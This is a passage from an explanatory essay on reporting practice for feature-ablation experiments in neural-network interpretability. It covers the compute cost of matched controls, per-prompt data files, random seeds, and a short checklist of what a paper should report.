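The controls take most of the computing. The invented report needs about 56,000 runs: 1,000 without ablation, 1,000 with the feature ablated, 4,000 for the two restoration experiments and 50,000 for the 50 matched controls. At five to ten tokens per prompt, that is 280,000 to 560,000 tokens. Cho and colleagues' text had 524,288 token positions, so the report takes about as much computing as one pass through that text. With long prompts or a very large model, the controls could take a lot of computing. Using 19 controls, the minimum for a p-value of 0.05, would save 31,000 runs.

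The clustered interval, the shares and the changed answers need no extra runs. The main demand is probably on the researcher's time, especially for writing varied templates and choosing fair controls.

Long requirements could also discourage people from publishing small or exploratory results. Joshi and colleagues say they don't want their checklist to raise barriers to publication, and they prefer a narrow claim with a clear scope to a broad one with weak support. Much of the detail can go in a data file with one row per prompt, containing the template, the feature's activation and the metric with and without ablation. For the invented experiment, the file would have 1,000 short rows, and readers could use it to recalculate everything except the controls and the restoration.

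The file should also record the random seeds and the identity of every control. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a study of how the choice of token position affects ablation results, describes two faults in its own code that changed published numbers. In one, adding an unrelated calculation shifted the bootstrap intervals. In the other, changing one feature in the candidate list made the program draw an almost entirely different sample. The study also audits the reporting of five other papers and notes that an auditor can't see a control that researchers ran but didn't report.

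For a short paper, this much is enough:

- the metric, the type of ablation, the token position and how the researcher chose the feature, including how many candidates there were
- the baseline and the raw change, with a clustered interval and the numbers of prompts and groups
- the share of prompts that moved each way, and the answers that changed in each direction
- the number of matched controls, and how many had at least as large an effect
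- for any percentage, its numerator, denominator and interval

The researcher can leave out d_z and t, as well as restoration if the paper makes no claim about a share. A researcher who can't run controls can still report that the effect is detectable and how often it goes in the same direction, but shouldn't describe the feature as special.
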